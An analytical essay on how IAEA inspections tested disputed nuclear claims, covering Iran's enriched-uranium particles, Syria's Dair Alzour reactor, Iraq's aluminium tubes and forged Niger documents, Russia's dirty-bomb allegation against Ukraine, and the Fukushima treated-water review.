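In 2003 environmental samples from Iran contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said that it had never enriched uranium to that level. It blamed centrifuge components that it had bought abroad through intermediaries, and which, it said, had arrived already contaminated. If this was false, Iran had either enriched the uranium itself in secret or obtained it from somebody else. (The particles were only one part of a much larger argument about Iran's programme.)

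To test the explanation, inspectors needed components that came from the same supplier but had never been in Iran. They could not simply go to the supplier's country, Pakistan, and take swipes, because it has never joined the NPT. Goldschmidt (2005), then head of the safeguards department, told the Board that another member state had delivered centrifuge components on 21 May 2005 and that analysing swipes from them would take about two months.

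Finding particles on the components with the same mix of isotopes as the particles in Iran would support Iran's account, because uranium that Iran had enriched itself would match only by coincidence. Laboratories can make a coincidental match less likely by measuring other isotopes besides uranium-235. Uranium also contains traces of uranium-234 and sometimes of uranium-236, which forms when uranium has been in a reactor. The proportions depend on the raw material and on how the plant enriched it. Clean components would have been much weaker evidence, because one batch can be dirtier than another and Iran might still have been telling the truth.

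The results mostly favoured Iran. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* credited the "active cooperation of Pakistan" and said that the analysis tended, "on balance", to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles. The agency had used the same cautious wording in its September 2005 report.

Some of the highly enriched particles had no match, and neither did particles of low-enriched uranium. In November 2005 the IAEA (2005) was still looking for their source and had taken samples in another country, at a place where Iran said the components had been stored. A year later the IAEA (2006) reported no further progress.

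The evidence that did match also has a weakness, because Pakistan chose the components. In its own laboratories the agency works hard to stop anyone from selecting or altering samples, but here it had to take what a government gave it. Pakistan probably had little reason to rig the comparison in Iran's favour, since contaminated parts were also evidence about its own secret enrichment work and what had leaked out of it. That is a judgement about motives, however, and the swipe samples could not confirm it.

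The agency's answer to this one technical question mostly favoured Iran, but it did Iran little good because other questions counted for more by then. On 24 September 2005, weeks after the agency's report, the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) passed with 22 votes in favour, one against and 12 abstentions, including Pakistan's. This finding was consistent with the agency's answer, because the Board acted on other material and activities that Iran had failed to report.

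### Syria: what was the building at Dair Alzour?

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the Director General told the Board in June 2008 that the agency had received information alleging that the building had been a reactor, not yet in operation and with no nuclear material inside. Syria denied the allegation. Inspectors visited that month, but Syria had cleared and levelled the site after the bombing, so they could not examine the building itself.

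Their swipes picked up particles of natural uranium that had been chemically processed. Syria said the particles came from the munitions Israel had used. This claim could be tested, and it fitted the evidence badly, because uranium munitions are normally made of depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and contains much less uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Natural uranium is, however, a suitable fuel for a reactor that uses graphite to slow its neutrons.

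The IAEA (2010) also listed Syrian purchases of pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite and barite, a mineral that can be added to concrete to block radiation. Syria said the purchases were civilian and unrelated to nuclear work. The agency judged that they could also have supported the construction of a reactor. Syria's atomic energy commission had bought the barite, and Syria's account of its use did not agree with other information the agency had.

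Each of these facts has a possible innocent explanation. Syria offered no documents to support its explanations and let nobody check them, as World Nuclear News noted at the time in *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" that Syria should have declared, and the Board's resolution repeated those words (IAEA, 2011). The qualifier "very likely" was warranted because Syria had destroyed the best evidence, and what remained supported a strong inference but not certainty.

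The Board found Syria in non-compliance on 9 June 2011 and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. Syria never fully answered the agency's questions. The finding stood for the next thirteen years, and the government did not accept it. In 2024, however, Syria let inspectors take samples at three places connected with Dair Alzour.

President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and his successors promised to cooperate, though progress was slow at first. Samples from one of the three places that inspectors had tested in 2024 contained many particles of processed natural uranium. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. The new authorities let inspectors return but had no information that could explain the particles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked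 to Site Bombed by Israel*.

Then, in a letter of 17 July 2026, Syria told the agency about an undeclared site. The Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* reports that US officials told the news site Axios the material there was uranium oxide, an early product of ore processing. Inspectors measured the material in August and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, according to Al-Monitor (2026). This was much stronger evidence than oxide would have been, because finished rods are made for a reactor, while oxide can be turned into several products.

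By late August, excavation at Dair Alzour had uncovered pipes and other cooling infrastructure. In a confidential report, the agency called this infrastructure "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". The Associated Press saw the report, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) published extracts. The agency also said it could now "establish" that the former government had failed to report nuclear material, facilities and activities. Al-Monitor (2026) lists the facilities as a reactor under construction, a plant that made its fuel, and a store for fuel and scrap.

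News agencies differed on how strong the conclusion was. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, wrote that the agency had confirmed that the building was "very likely" a reactor, which would mean the wording had not changed since 2011. Other accounts quote stronger language. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, was blunter still in public, saying that the reactor was nearly complete (Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026) and that its design suited the production of weapons material.

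The new government gains from exposing the old one, which is a good reason to prefer the measurements to the government's statements. Inspectors verified the 73 tonnes of uranium metal themselves, and that much metal would be very hard to fake.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted unanimously to close the Syrian case. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past* (2026) reports applause in the room. The resolution, proposed by four Arab states, lifted the 2011 finding and asked Grossi to keep reporting as the digging continues. The uranium stays in Syria under the agency's seals and cameras. In *Syria*, Farrey (2026) congratulated the country on behalf of the United Kingdom for dealing with questions that had been open for fifteen years.

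Syria also provides an independent check on the agency's judgement. In 2011 the agency inferred from dust, purchases and a levelled site that Syria had built a reactor, which the government denied. Later excavation confirmed the inference. Most such inferences are never tested, and one success doesn't establish how often they are right.

### What did cooperation change?

The table applies the three tests to each dispute, with Syria entered twice because its government changed.

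| Case | Cooperation | Technical question resolved? | Answer accepted? | Decisions followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | North Korea refused access to two sites | In part: one run ruled out, quantity unknown | No | A referral to the UN, but no access to the sites |
| South Africa, 1993 | Full, after a late disclosure | Yes, within measurement error | Yes | Yes, ordinary inspections |
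| Iran's particles, 2005 | Pakistan supplied components | Mostly | By Iran, as far as it went | Few: the Board acted on other grounds |
| Syria, 2011 | Almost none after one visit | Only as "very likely" | No | A referral to the UN, with no action |
| Syria, 2026 | Access and disclosure by a new government | Yes | Yes | Yes, the Board closed the case |

Inspectors needed little cooperation to show that a state's account was wrong. Samples taken in North Korea contradicted its account, and the isotopes found at Dair Alzour fitted poorly with Syria's explanation that they came from bombs. Both governments had allowed just enough early access for inspectors to collect this evidence, perhaps without realising how much a laboratory could learn from so little material.

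Replacing a false account with a true one was harder. Inspectors needed to know how much plutonium North Korea had separated, or exactly what had stood at Dair Alzour, and the evidence was underground. South Africa opened its archives, and the new Syrian authorities dug. When a government refused to help, the agency could say only that it was unable to verify something or that something was very likely, and the government could keep denying it for a long time in either case.

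Sometimes the help that matters most comes from a state other than the one under suspicion. Iran could not prove where its particles came from by opening its own buildings to inspectors, because the evidence was in Pakistan. The agency had no right to demand that evidence and was fortunate to get it.

A finding of non-compliance was useful even when the state refused to cooperate. It made the refusal itself a breach, so the Board did not have to prove what the state had refused to reveal. It also gave later governments a reason to settle the matter. Syria's new leaders inherited a formal finding and a list of unanswered questions, and they had a reason to clear both if they wanted normal relations with other governments. That reason would have been weaker if the agency had dropped the matter in 2011. But a finding could not make the government concerned give a full account. Six years after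 the Board's decision, the agency still could not verify North Korea's declaration. Syria under Assad allowed some sampling in 2024 but never fully answered the agency's questions.

Governments consider what inspectors are likely to find when they decide whether to cooperate, so the table doesn't prove that cooperation produces agreement. The evidence settled matters most completely for governments that no longer had anything to lose from it. South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it, and Syria's new rulers were exposing the previous government's secret. North Korea and Assad's Syria expected, with good reason, that the truth would hurt them.

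## Has the agency refuted accusations made by governments?

In North Korea, Syria and Iran, inspectors tested what a government said about itself. The agency has also examined accusations that one government made against another, and in three prominent cases its evidence favoured the accused. The United States alleged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, Russia alleged that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", and China accused Japan of endangering the Pacific with water from a wrecked nuclear plant.

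### Iraq: the tubes, the magnets and the uranium

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. For the next four years, other governments had to judge the country's weapons work from intelligence, much of it about purchases. In November 2002 the Security Council's Resolution 1441 sent inspectors back with exceptional rights, including immediate access to any site. The IAEA handled nuclear inspections, while a separate UN commission led by the IAEA's former head, Hans Blix, covered missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

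ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, told the Council on 7 March 2003 in his statement *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that the agency had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 that had not been inspected before. His staff were also sampling the air every week and had driven radiation detectors about 2,000 km in three weeks, through army camps, factories and residential areas.

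The most prominent allegation concerned high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 mm across, that Iraq had tried to buy in large numbers. President George W. Bush told the UN in September 2002 that they were for enriching uranium. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a tube so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and an uneven tube can vibrate until it breaks. Iraq said it was making artillery rockets, but it had specified very tight tolerances (permitted deviations from the exact size), which US officials thought needlessly strict for rockets.

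At the inspectors' request, Iraq provided design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples from the rocket project, which the inspectors checked against interviews with the staff. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, the project made little progress, and a series of committees changed the specifications. ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were "not likely" to have been for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

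Most of this evidence came from the accused government, which had deceived inspectors before. Still, it would have been hard to forge more than fifteen years of minutes, drawings and purchase records that agreed with one another and with what engineers said in interviews. The agency had also brought in centrifuge manufacturing experts from several countries. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy had reached a similar view of the tubes before the war, although other American analysts overruled them.

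The allegation about magnets was similar. Some centrifuges use a magnet to hold the top of the spinning tube in place without touching it. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council in February 2003 that Iraq had been trying to buy a plant to make suitable magnets. Iraq had declared magnets of twelve designs, and inspectors traced earlier purchases to missile guidance systems, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones. Specialists examined the drawings, tested samples and found that none of the declared magnets could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing.

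Iraq had indeed signed a contract for a magnet production line in June 2001. The supplier had not delivered the line, and Iraqi documents and staff indicated that it never would. ElBaradei was more guarded about the magnets than about the tubes. He said that Iraq probably had the expertise to make centrifuge magnets, that his staff were still reviewing the matter, and that they would keep watching the relevant equipment.

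The third allegation was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, Bush had cited British intelligence that Iraq had recently sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa". The agency obtained documents from several governments that pointed to a sale agreed between 1999 and 2001. Its staff compared the format, contents and signatures of these documents with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. They concluded that the documents were "not authentic", and outside experts agreed.

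This was the firmest of the three findings, because no later inspection could change the fact that the contract was forged. But it disproved only the sale described in the documents, and did not rule out that someone had asked about buying uranium. ElBaradei called only "these specific allegations" unfounded. Iraq itself had told the agency that an Iraqi official visited Niger in February 1999, and the British government continued to maintain that it had other intelligence about attempts to buy uranium.

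He concluded overall that three months of intrusive inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived weapons programme. He also acknowledged that Iraq had become more cooperative in the previous three weeks, possibly because of growing international pressure. Much of that pressure came from the American troops gathering in the Gulf, so the threat of invasion probably helped inspectors collect evidence that weakened the American case for war.

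### Why Washington went ahead

Powell replied at the same meeting that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, shortly before everyone learned otherwise, so the Council should treat a similar conclusion with caution. He also cited information from a European country whose experts judged the tubes' tolerances too exact for unguided rockets. Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was "frankly" wrong and that the agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam Hussein was doing.

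The argument from the agency's record had some merit, since its inspectors had missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. But the inspectors of 2003 had far wider rights of access, and agency staff knew Iraq's nuclear industry extremely well after spending much of the 1990s uncovering and dismantling that programme. ElBaradei had just answered Powell's point about the tubes by explaining how their tolerances had come about.

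The agency could not answer the rest of Washington's case for war, which rested on chemical and biological weapons and on Iraq's long defiance of the Security Council. The US government could therefore lose the nuclear argument and still think the war justified. Other Council members, including France, Germany and Russia, concluded from the inspectors' reports that inspections should continue. The United States, Britain and Spain gave up seeking a further resolution because they lacked the votes. The invasion began on 20 March 2003, thirteen days after ElBaradei spoke.

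The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, then searched occupied Iraq with access to captured documents and imprisoned officials. Its main report, published in autumn 2004, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The group judged that the tubes were most probably for rockets. It found no evidence that the magnet production line was linked to centrifuges or that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

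Investigators working for the government that had dismissed the agency's findings confirmed that the agency had been right on all three points. The White House had already conceded in July 2003 that the sentence about African uranium should not have been in the president's speech. Before the war, inspectors had resolved the technical question well enough for an open-minded government to act on the answer, but the only government whose decision mattered by then did not accept it.

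### Ukraine: a dirty bomb at three addresses

A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. It cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but it can contaminate a neighbourhood and cause panic. On 23 October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian defence minister told several Western counterparts that Ukraine was preparing to use a dirty bomb. The Jerusalem Post reported that some Ukrainian and Western officials suspected Russia wanted a pretext for exploding one of its own and blaming Kyiv.

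Russia had named places, so its claim was unusually easy to test. Ukraine denied the allegation and asked the agency in writing to inspect the places. President Vladimir Putin also called for an inspection on 27 October, according to Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity*. The agency first announced visits to two sites. It said on 31 October that inspections had begun and on 3 November that it had completed them at three sites.

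The three sites were the Institute for Nuclear Research in Kyiv, a uranium processing plant in Zhovti Vody and a machine-building plant in Dnipro. The IAEA reported that its inspectors had "unfettered access", carried out everything they had planned and found no indications of undeclared nuclear activities or materials. They also took environmental samples. Andreikovets reports in *No signs of Ukraineʼs preparation of a “dirty bomb” have been detected* that Grossi later said inspectors had confirmed there was no evidence of misuse of nuclear material at the sites. Andreikovets adds that the samples had apparently revealed nothing suspicious.

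On 17 November the agency's Board passed a resolution welcoming the finding. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA does not find evidence of ‘dirty bombs’ in Ukraine* (2022) printed an extract, which described the visits as "complementary accesses", the term for inspectors' extra visits under the Additional Protocol. Ukraine had accepted the protocol years earlier, so the inspectors already had a legal procedure for the visits it requested.

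Russia rejected the agency's conclusion, The Jerusalem Post reported. A reasoned objection was possible, because a dirty bomb needs no uranium or plutonium. Someone could build one in any warehouse with caesium or cobalt from a medical or industrial radiation source. The inspectors had shown only that they found no sign of such work at the three sites Russia had pointed to. That was enough to discredit Russia's original accusation, and Russia would have needed new evidence to support a broader one.

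### Fukushima: what is in the water

In the Japanese case, by contrast, the government had invited the agency to review the safety of its plan, and nobody suspected Japan of hiding a weapons programme.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, and the fuel in three reactors melted. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has pumped water over the fuel ever since to cool it. That water becomes radioactive, as does groundwater that seeps into the buildings. A filtering plant called the Advanced Liquid Processing System (ALPS) removes most of the radioactive substances but leaves tritium.

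Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen with two neutrons in its nucleus and a half-life of about 12.3 years. Because it is hydrogen, it forms part of the water molecule itself, so filters that catch dissolved metals let it through. Its radiation is too weak to get through the skin, so it is a health concern mainly when people swallow or inhale it. Nuclear plants around the world routinely release some.

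With its tanks filling up, Japan decided in 2021 to dilute the water and release it into the sea over about thirty years. In the release that ended on 13 November 2026, TEPCO discharged 7,835 tonnes of treated water containing about 1.4 trillion becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of tritium, according to Xinhua's *Japan's cumulative release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater tops 190,000 tonnes* (2026). That is about 179,000 becquerels per litre before dilution. TEPCO has to dilute the water by a factor of about 120 to get below its operating limit of 1,500 becquerels per litre.

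The limits and the seawater measurement in the table come from *処理水放出後の海水と魚、6か国とIAEAの分析値がほぼ一致* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 about sample results that the agency published in October 2026.

| Water | Tritium (becquerels per litre) |
|---|---|
| Treated water in the November 2026 release, before dilution | about 179,000 |
| Japan's legal limit for discharge | 60,000 |
| World Health Organization guideline for drinking water | 10,000 |
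| TEPCO's operating limit after dilution | 1,500 |
| Seawater about 500 metres from the plant, September 2025 | 0.099 |

Nobody would drink the discharged water, which is mostly seawater, but someone who drank two litres a day at the operating limit would take in about 1.1 million becquerels of tritium in a year. The standard conversion for swallowed tritium puts the radiation dose at about 0.02 millisieverts, less than a hundredth of what an average person receives from natural sources.

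### The review and the laboratories

Japan and the agency signed the terms of the review on 8 July 2021, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The IAEA says Grossi appointed a task force of agency staff and independent experts from eleven countries. These included China, Russia and South Korea, whose publics or governments were among the most doubtful.

The task force examined the plan against international safety standards. Several laboratories independently measured parts of the same water sample, as laboratories do with swipe samples, so readers did not have to rely on the operator's measurements alone. The agency published its first comparison of the laboratories' results for water from the tanks in May 2023.

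On 4 July 2023 Grossi handed the comprehensive report to Japan's prime minister. The IAEA concluded that the discharge plan was consistent with the relevant safety standards and would have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment". It added that it would need to revisit many of the technical questions once the discharge began, which happened on 24 August. Scientists had collected samples from the sea in November 2022, but the first comparison of them did not appear until January 2024, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Daiichi ALPS Treated Water Discharge*.

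The later comparisons are more informative because more outsiders took part. In September 2025, as 日本時事新聞 describes, a boat took surface water about 500 metres from the plant, and foreign experts could fill containers from their own laboratories. The next day, scientists collected flounder from a local fish market. Ten laboratories, from the IAEA and from Japan, China, South Korea, New Zealand, Russia and Switzerland, analysed the water, and seven of them analysed the fish.

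The agency calculated a reference value from the results and gave each laboratory a score:

**ζ = (laboratory's value − reference value) / uncertainty of the difference**

A score between −3 and 3 counts as agreement. All seven laboratories agreed on the radioactive caesium in the flounder. Their results ranged from 0.308 to 0.355 becquerels per kilogram, and the Chinese laboratory's was 0.341. Japan's legal limit for food is 100.

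Moscow State University reported the only outlier for tritium in the seawater. Its result of 3.33 becquerels per litre was about 34 times the reference value and received a score of 31. Those figures imply an uncertainty of only about 0.1 becquerels, so the laboratory was confident in a result that was badly wrong. The agency excluded the result and asked the university to check its method. The Chinese laboratory had found less than 0.2 becquerels in the same water, which supports the exclusion, even though excluding a sceptical country's result looks bad. Even the Russian figure was far below any of the limits.

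A weakness of this kind of test is that a laboratory can pass with a wrong answer if it reports a large enough uncertainty. The Moscow laboratory would have passed with the same value if it had reported an uncertainty of 1.1 becquerels. The Chinese, South Korean and Swiss laboratories could not detect the tritium and so received no score for it. The precise agreement on tritium came from laboratories in Japan and New Zealand and from the IAEA. The Chinese result set a low upper limit on the amount but did not confirm the exact figure.

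### China's objections

Chinese officials have raised several objections to the review, some of them reasonable. Japan asked the agency to assess one option, release into the sea, and the agency did not compare it with evaporating the water or storing it for longer. Grossi acknowledged in his foreword that the report neither recommended nor endorsed Japan's policy. A finding that the discharge is safe does not establish that it was the best choice, and Japanese officials sometimes blurred the difference.

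Officials in Beijing also questioned the samples. For the early comparisons, TEPCO collected water from a few of the plant's roughly one thousand tanks. The second comparison covered two tanks. The criticism was fair in 2023, when the agency had few measurements of its own to support conclusions about the tanks it had not sampled. TEPCO tests every batch before release, but that does not reassure anyone who distrusts TEPCO.

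Another objection is that the filters have to work for decades, and no report written in 2023 could guarantee how they would perform in 2040. Much of the stored water still exceeded the limits for substances other than tritium after its first treatment and had to be treated again. The agency has responded by continuing to check. *Involvement of the IAEA During and After the Discharge*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, reports that the agency had carried out five reviews by December 2025 and found nothing inconsistent with the safety standards.

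Chinese officials also reject comparisons with ordinary nuclear plants, including Chinese plants that release more tritium, because the Fukushima water has touched melted fuel and may contain other substances. Laboratories can test for these substances. In the seawater samples from September 2025, the reference values were under a thousandth of a becquerel per litre for strontium-90 and about five thousandths for caesium-137, and every laboratory that received a score agreed with them. These tiny amounts include whatever remained in the sea from the 2011 accident.

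The agency did not try to answer the complaint that Japan acted "unilaterally", a word that appears regularly in Chinese state media. The complaint is about whether one country may put even a harmless amount of radioactive material into a shared ocean without its neighbours' consent, which cannot be settled by measurement.

### The bans and the added sampling

China banned all Japanese seafood in August 2023, when the discharge began. In September 2024 Japan and the agency agreed to let other countries' laboratories take part in extra sampling of the treated water, the sea and the fish. The first sampling mission took place the following month, and the twelfth on 7 October 2026. On one mission, experts from Belgium, China, South Korea, Russia and Switzerland collected treated water at the plant before it was diluted, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Publication of the Report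 on the Analytical Results of the Additional Measures* (2026).

The sampling gave Beijing a way to change its position. When China partly lifted the ban in June 2025, its customs administration said that long-term international monitoring and China's own independent sampling had detected no abnormalities, according to TRT World's *China partially lifts ban on seafood imports from Japan*. China still barred seafood from ten prefectures, including Fukushima and Tokyo, but it had publicly accepted the most important measurements, partly because its own scientists had helped take them.

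The thaw lasted less than half a year. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, infuriated Beijing with remarks about a possible conflict over Taiwan, and China stopped the imports again. Jiji Press' *China uses its Japan fisheries import ban as diplomatic card* quotes a Japanese food company official saying China's actions had no scientific basis. He has an obvious interest in the matter, but the timing supports him, since nobody had reported a change in the water.

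By 13 November 2026, TEPCO had released about 196,000 tonnes of water in 25 rounds and had about 1.22 million tonnes left in its tanks. Chinese scientists were still taking part in the sampling, and in June they collected seawater alongside Grossi, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA’s Grossi joins seawater sampling at Fukushima Daiichi* (2026). Chinese state media still called the discharge "nuclear-contaminated wastewater", as in People's Daily Online's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026).

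Opposition continued in Japan too. In August 2026 the head of the national fisheries federation said the federation still opposed releasing the water without the understanding of fishermen and the public, according to Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026). He complained of lost export markets and falling prices for products such as sea cucumbers. Fishermen can lose their livelihoods when buyers are afraid, even without good reason, so a safety finding does not answer their objection.

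### Did the agency's endorsement change public opinion?

The best direct evidence comes from an online experiment in Japan in December 2023, four months after the discharge began. *How Scientific Discourses Affect Risk Perception* (Aoyagi and Ogura, 2024), a preliminary conference draft, describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 2,315 people to three groups. One group answered the questions without reading a text first. Another first read a short text on why the discharge was safe, which quoted the IAEA's conclusion about "negligible" impact. The third read a text on its possible dangers, which included the argument that the agency's report was not neutral because it relied on information from the Japanese government and TEPCO.

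The safety text did not change support for the discharge, but people who read it were slightly more concerned about health and the environment than people who had read nothing. The text on dangers lowered support, and it raised concern by more than the safety text did. Both texts affected concern most clearly among people who already favoured nuclear power, whereas one would expect the opposite if people simply accepted the arguments that suited them.

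The draft shows the sizes of these effects only in charts, but the sample size suggests what the experiment could detect. Each group had about 770 people, who answered on a five-point scale. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be roughly 0.12 points. The result on support therefore rules out a large gain from the safety text, though the experiment could have missed a small one.

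The experiment also cannot isolate the IAEA's influence. The safety text contained reassurances besides the agency's conclusion, and it opened with a description of radioactive water that the first group never saw. Aoyagi and Ogura suggest that simply reading about the policy may have raised concern. To measure the effect of the endorsement, researchers would need to give two groups texts that differ only in whether they include the sentence about the IAEA. Many participants had probably already heard the agency's conclusion by December 2023, so reading it again would be less likely to change their views.

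Japanese opinion shifted, but the timing suggests that the July 2023 report contributed little. In the newspaper Asahi Shimbun's polls, 45 per cent opposed the discharge in February 2022 and 51 per cent supported it in March 2023, according to Islands Business' *Japan turns to livestreamed fish in Fukushima safety campaign*. Support was still only a little over half in August, after the report had come out. In face-to-face surveys that Aoyagi and Ogura commissioned, the share of people who were concerned fell from 51 per cent in April to 42.6 per cent in early August. The report may have contributed to that fall, but the government's publicity may have too.

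*Public Unease about Discharging ALPS Treated Water into the Sea* (Kitada, 2024) reports, from opinion polls and a web survey, that approval rose markedly soon after the discharge started. Within Japan, the reputation of Japanese seafood did not suffer the damage that many had feared. Seeing nothing bad happen may have persuaded people more than the experts' earlier assurances did.

The agency faced a more sceptical audience in South Korea, where 84 per cent disapproved of the discharge plan shortly before the report, according to a newspaper survey cited by Michigan Public (2023). The opposition Democratic Party called the report a "predetermined conclusion" and cited a Reuters account that Grossi had acknowledged disagreement among the experts, according to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Report Government Review*. *Overwhelmingly Negative Reaction to Fukushima Radioactive Wastewater Release*,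 on the blog Blue Roof Politics, reports a Gallup Korea survey in which 75 per cent were concerned about the discharge. Even among conservatives, whose own government had accepted the agency's finding, the figure was 58 per cent.

In China, the polling company Morning Consult tracked attitudes to Japan rather than to the water. After the agency cleared the release, the share of adults with very unfavourable views of Japan rose in the weeks before the water was discharged and jumped afterwards, according to Morning Consult's *Survey Data Confirms Beijing's Fukushima Attacks Resonate With Chinese Public*. Chinese media were campaigning against the discharge at the time, and the agency's technical report evidently did little to offset their campaign.

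### Why did only one accusation fade?

Russia largely stopped raising its allegation about the three Ukrainian sites in diplomacy after November 2022, although Russian officials have occasionally made similar claims since. The United States maintained its case against Iraq until after the invasion. China's dispute with Japan has continued through more than three years of reassuring measurements.

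The Russian claim was easier to check because it concerned work supposedly under way at named addresses, and inspectors could examine all of them within days. Bush's claim covered a whole country and several years of purchases, so inspectors still had other places and purchases to ask about after each answer. The claim that the Fukushima discharge will be harmful extends decades into the future, so no set of samples can settle it.

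The speed of the inspection probably mattered too. The agency had a result eleven days after the Russian defence minister's telephone calls. Its report on Iraq, by contrast, came when American and British troops were already in position and their governments had staked their reputations on the case for war. Russia had no comparable commitment to the dirty bomb story and could drop it easily.

Russia may also have stopped pressing the allegation for reasons that had little to do with the inspectors. Western governments had rejected it from the start and warned Russia against using it as a pretext. If Russia wanted a pretext, those warnings may have been enough to deter it. If it only wanted to unsettle Ukraine's allies for a week or two, it had no reason to continue. The inspection made the claim harder to revive, but nobody outside the Russian government knows why Russia stopped pressing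 it.

None of the three governments backed down because of the agency's findings alone. Russia rejected the finding, and the United States gave up its claims about Iraq after its own search team found nothing. China eased its ban after adding its own sampling to the international monitoring. Taking part made the measurements harder for China to dispute but did not commit it to any policy, and five months later it reimposed the ban in a dispute over Taiwan.

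## What has the dispute over Iran done to the agency's authority?

The dispute over Iran has tested the agency for longer than any other. It began in 2002, when the United States told the agency about an enrichment plant that Iran had not reported, and in November 2026 inspectors were still asking for access to Iranian sites.

### Three sets of broken seals

Iran had let inspectors seal some of its equipment to show that it had paused its enrichment work, but it removed such seals three times. In mid-2004, annoyed by a critical Board resolution, it took them off research centrifuges and resumed making and testing the machines. In August 2005 its workers cut seals at a plant in Isfahan that turns uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges need. In January 2006 they removed seals at the Natanz enrichment plant.

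Weichselbraun, the anthropologist who followed the metal seals through Vienna, shows that reactions to the seals' removal did not match the damage to monitoring. Only the first removal hampered the inspectors, who reported that without the seals their monitoring "cannot be considered effective". In 2005 Iran gave notice and asked the inspectors to keep monitoring. An agency spokeswoman said that the inspectors had simply gone from monitoring a frozen plant to monitoring an active one.

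Yet the 2004 removal caused no comparable outcry. When Weichselbraun asked about the seals of 2004 to 2006, an Iranian diplomat who had taken part in the talks corrected her: "you mean 2005 and 2006". The 2005 removal led to an emergency Board meeting within days, and the American envoy held up a seal at a press conference. The Board found Iran in non-compliance that September and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, weeks after the third removal.

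Weichselbraun attributes the change to the Paris Agreement of November 2004, in which Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend conversion and enrichment while they negotiated a lasting deal. A broken seal had mostly been a problem for inspectors, but after the agreement it looked like a broken promise to three governments. Iran replied that the Europeans had broken their promises first, by preparing an offer far below what it had expected.

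The agreement probably isn't the whole explanation. In 2004 Iran was making and testing centrifuges. It began processing uranium in 2005 and resumed enrichment in 2006, and these steps mattered more to anyone worried about a bomb. A new conservative president also took office in August 2005. But the inspectors' evidence had changed little. The Board based its non-compliance finding largely on breaches that ElBaradei had reported in November 2003, and some critics asked why the same facts had not amounted to non-compliance then.

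### Documents from other governments

The agency also had to consider whether Iran had worked on a weapon, and much of the evidence came from other governments. The best-known part, a collection of papers called the "alleged studies", described Iranian work in 2002 and 2003 on fitting a new spherical payload into the Shahab-3 missile. Iran called the papers forgeries. Some of the governments that supplied them did not let the agency give Iran copies, so Iran had to answer accusations it could not fully examine.

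Unlike in the Niger case, inspectors had few genuine documents for comparison, so they checked whether their sources agreed. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) says that in 2011 the agency judged the information "overall, credible". It came from several governments, the agency's own work and Iran itself, and was consistent about the technology, the people, the organisations and the dates.

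Agreement among sources is strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose a false story has a one in five chance of gaining support from any one source. The chance that three independent sources all support it is 0.2³, or one in 125. If all three got the story from the same file, the chance is still one in five. Outsiders could not tell which case was closer to the truth, because the agency did not name the governments.

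Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer and former director at the agency who had led inspections in Iraq, was a prominent critic. He objected in 2012 that most of the evidence was old, that readers could not evaluate claims from unnamed governments, and that the Niger forgery should have made the agency more careful. He also questioned an allegation that Iran had installed a large chamber at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, to contain explosive tests for a weapon. Kelley argued that a country developing its first bomb didn't need such a chamber, because it could do the tests outdoors.

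### What inspectors could check in 2015

In July 2015 Iran and six major powers signed a deal that limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran also agreed to help the agency resolve the old questions by the end of the year.

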